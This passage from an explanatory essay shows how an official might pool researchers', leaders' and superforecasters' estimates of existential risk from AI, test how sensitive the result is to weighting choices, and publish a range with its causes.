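| | The same, with the sceptics at 0.996 | 0.94 |
| Median or mean | Means for researchers and leaders | 0.84 |
| Effect of effort | None | 0.86 |
| | Odds multiplied by 5 | 0.92 |
| Chance of the effort | 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Weight on herself | 0 | 0.91 |
| | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The choice of whom to include affects the answer most. Including one self-selected audience from a public event, with the same weight as the other groups, lowers the answer by about 8 points. The official can defend leaving that audience out because most of them had no special knowledge and they answered a slightly different question, but she needs to apply the same standard to groups whose answers she likes.

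The choices can also all push the result in the same direction. If she uses means, leaves out the sceptics, assumes that effort achieves nothing and gives her own view a weight of 0.25, the result is 0.70. If she uses the logarithmic pool, includes the sceptics at 0.996, assumes that effort multiplies the odds by five and ignores her own view, the result is 0.98. The remaining risk is more than fifteen times as large in the first case.

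### How others have handled the spread

One analyst plotted the individual forecasts from the 2022 tournament on a logarithmic scale. He described himself as sceptical of existential risk and had done paid work for the tournament's organisers. Leaving aside people who answered exactly zero, the highest of the 88 superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts put that risk between one in a thousand and near certainty. Their highest forecast for 2030 was about ten billion times their lowest.

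The groups' medians were much closer together. The experts' median risk estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 36 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The analyst concluded that people disagree more within groups than between them, and that no group can claim complete expertise on the question.

Much of this spread hardly matters for a decision. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in a trillion would probably make the same choices about AI. The shares of researchers who put the risk above 10% or 25% are therefore more useful to the official than the number of orders of magnitude the estimates span.

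Ordinary summary statistics also work badly here. For extinction from AI by 2030, the tournament's report gave a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points for superforecasters whose median was 0.0001%. When a reader questioned the figure, a member of the institute's staff confirmed it but agreed that it was somewhat misleading, because a few people had given very high answers. The report's charts also cut off the highest forecasts, including one of 21.9%. Quartiles or a list of all the answers would have been clearer.

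Hanania thinks outsiders can usually trust experts when they agree, but that the spread of estimates in the surveys shows a field that can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, since in either case people should try to make the risk far smaller. The reply is persuasive for precautions that require little sacrifice, but less so for those that require a lot, such as halting AI development for decades, which an official might support at 17% but not at 2%.

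### Checks before publishing

The official should make five checks before she publishes a credence.

1. **Do the figures answer the same question?** Here they don't. She corrected the sceptics' figure and tested a correction to the leaders', but she could not correct for the researchers' missing end date.
2. **Is every probability possible?** She should check each group separately, as well as the pool.
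3. **Does one person or one near-zero estimate drive the result?** In 2021 the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of arguments for high AI risk, put the risk by 2070 at 0.00002%. If she used his figure for the sceptics, the logarithmic pool before any effort would rise from 0.92 to 0.998, and the linear pool would stay at 0.88.
4. **Do any of the sources repeat the others?** *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* found that the models' answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' answers to the same question, and that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Adding the models as a fourth group would hardly change the pool, but it would make experts seem to agree more than they do.
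5. **Would a reasonable change of weights reverse the decision?** If it would, she should not present the decision as following from the experts' views.

The last check is whether changing the weights would change a specific decision. Suppose the official will fund the effort if it raises the chance of success by at least 2 percentage points. Under the linear pool, the gain is about 7 points. The sceptics alone put it at 1.3, but if she divided the remaining weight equally between the other two groups, she would refuse only if the sceptics had more than 91% of the total. No evidence about their track record could justify that much weight, so her decision doesn't depend on the weights.

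Her decision depends on how much she thinks the effort would achieve. She assumed it would double the odds of success. If it multiplied them by less than about 1.2, the pooled gain would fall below 2 points and she would refuse the money. She took great care over the three medians but guessed this factor, so better evidence about what the effort would achieve would help her more than another survey of p(doom).

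### Giving a range and its causes

If the official published only 0.89, readers might take it for a measurement. They couldn't tell that it includes a guess about effort, or that it would be 0.81 with one more group. She should therefore also publish the range from 0.70 to 0.98 and explain which choices lead to each end.

Reporting a range without explaining what produces it would also mislead, because it would look like an opinion poll's margin of error. Pollsters can calculate how often their intervals will contain the true figure, but the official has only calculated what follows from different assumptions, and the true probability could lie outside the range.

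Readers who know the causes can replace any choice they reject. Someone who thinks the leaders are alarmists can leave them out and get 0.93, while someone who thinks the superforecasters misunderstood AI can use 0.85. The official can also see what to revise when she gets new evidence. Evidence that a safety policy works would change her factor for effort, while evidence that AI is progressing quickly would lower the sceptics' figure towards 0.90.

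Her entry could read: "0.89, if governments make a modest effort that doubles the odds of success. Reasonable alternatives range from 0.70 to 0.98, depending mainly on whose estimates I include, whether I use means or medians, and how much I think effort helps." The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that effort doubles the odds. The organisers of the next survey could replace it with respondents' own estimates by asking each for two probabilities of success, one with a stated effort and one without it.
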